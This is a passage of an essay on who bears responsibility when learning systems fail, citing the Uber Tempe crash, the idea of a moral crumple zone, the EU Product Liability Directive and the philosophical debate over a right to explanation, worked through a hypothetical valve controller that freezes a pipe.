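Rules that require logs leave open who is to blame for the events recorded in them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold an operator or manufacturer responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control what it would do. The maker of a conventional controller writes its rules, and an operator who has read the manual knows roughly how it will behave. But if a machine changes its own rules as it runs, Matthias argued, nobody has enough control over its actions to be blamed for them. One of his examples is a lift that keeps learning while in use and one day leaves a passenger waiting on an upper floor.

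This describes a controller that retrains every day better than it describes Swift, whose weights were fixed before it raced. But designers may also be unable to predict what a fixed network will do on a January night unlike any they tested.

In practice, someone usually gets the blame, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that it is often the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She called this person a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, quotes her description of a human who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

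In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's records that its software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

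The driver was at fault, since an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber was also partly at fault, because it had designed a task that many people fail at. One person had the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, with too little to keep her alert. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road.

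Rules that require human oversight can create the same problem in a plant. Suppose the cooling plant's owner meets every such rule by giving a night operator an alarm and a stop button. If the network opens the valve fully when the water is at 8 degrees, the water reaches 2 degrees in about 58 seconds. An operator who also watches 20 other buildings has little chance of finding the cause and stopping it in time. CISA adds that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so the operator may be least able to take over when the controller fails.

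### The people who decided earlier

Critics of Matthias focus on decisions people make before a machine fails. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that complex technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people choose how to assign responsibility for it. Society can bar a company from deploying a machine unless someone agrees to answer for it. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

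The second condition is easier to check than the first. For the frozen pipe, an investigator can look for the people who made these decisions:

- The supplier tested the controller only from May to August.
- The owner allowed it to run in January.
- An engineer left out the simple monitor that would have closed the valve at 2.4 degrees.

None of them could have predicted the command that froze the pipe, but each could have known that nobody had tested the controller in winter. A person can be negligent in taking a risk without knowing exactly how the harm will occur. To establish this, the investigator needs test reports, approvals and emails, but does not need to interpret the controller's weights.

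Matthias's argument is stronger when everyone did their job well. If the supplier had tested the controller through several winters and the owner had installed a monitor, but the pipe still froze because of a combination of faults that no one could reasonably have foreseen, it may be right to blame nobody. The same is true of some accidents with conventional machines. The law can still decide who bears the cost without finding anyone at fault.

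The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for some victims. It will apply to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the person shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court has to presume it. The manufacturer then has a reason to find an explanation, because it can avoid paying if it proves that its controller was not the cause. The directive covers only individuals and excludes property they use exclusively for work, so the owner of the office building would have to rely on the contract with the supplier or on national law.

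### Should explanations be compulsory?

Some philosophers think that people are owed more than compensation. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a right to explanation based on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. People need to know how a decision was made to correct mistakes and hold someone accountable. For example, if a paratransit passenger's rides are always late and the service tells her only that its planner is on time for 95% of trips, she can't tell whether she is unlucky or the service has the wrong address for her. An explanation that mentions the address would let her correct it.

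Engineers also need to know the reasons for a system's decisions in order to correct it, as KataGo's developer discovered when the program was trained on known attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones. Rudin argues for readable models partly because of this need. But it does not establish that every operator or member of the public has a right to those reasons.

Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, tested reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Clinical trials gave them good grounds for using these drugs. Plausible theories, however, have led doctors to use treatments that proved useless or harmful. London concluded that regulators should ask for evidence that a system is accurate in a specific use and not reject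 an accurate system just because nobody can explain it.

The comparison works fairly well for the valve controller, which makes millions of similar decisions with easily measured results. It works less well for a network that changes every day, because each new version is like a new drug, and for rare events, which a trial of a few thousand hours can easily miss. These differences call for better tests and a reliable monitor, but they would not by themselves make an explanation necessary.

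In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. A plant operator can explain opening a valve by saying that the water was getting warm. Nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain, even though her stated reason may not be the real one. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of AI decisions should also be everyday ones that give aims and reasons. They do not argue that AI decisions need no explanation.

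Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, including automated transport. One reason to agree is that a supplier can install the same network in a thousand buildings, and every copy may fail on the same cold night, whereas an operator's bad habit affects one plant. Another is that people can usually rely on a shared understanding of human aims. If an operator says she wanted to cool the water, she is probably right, but the same statement about a network may be a guess based on its reward function.

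The two sides often have different kinds of decisions in mind. Vredenburgh is concerned with decisions about people, who may need to challenge them. Nobody needs to challenge a single valve command, so London's standard is enough for most such commands. The heating network that cuts off a street is harder to classify, because the controller responds only to pressures and temperatures, but the decision leaves people without heat. Those residents have at least as much reason to contest it as the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, but EU law gives only the customer a clear right to an explanation.
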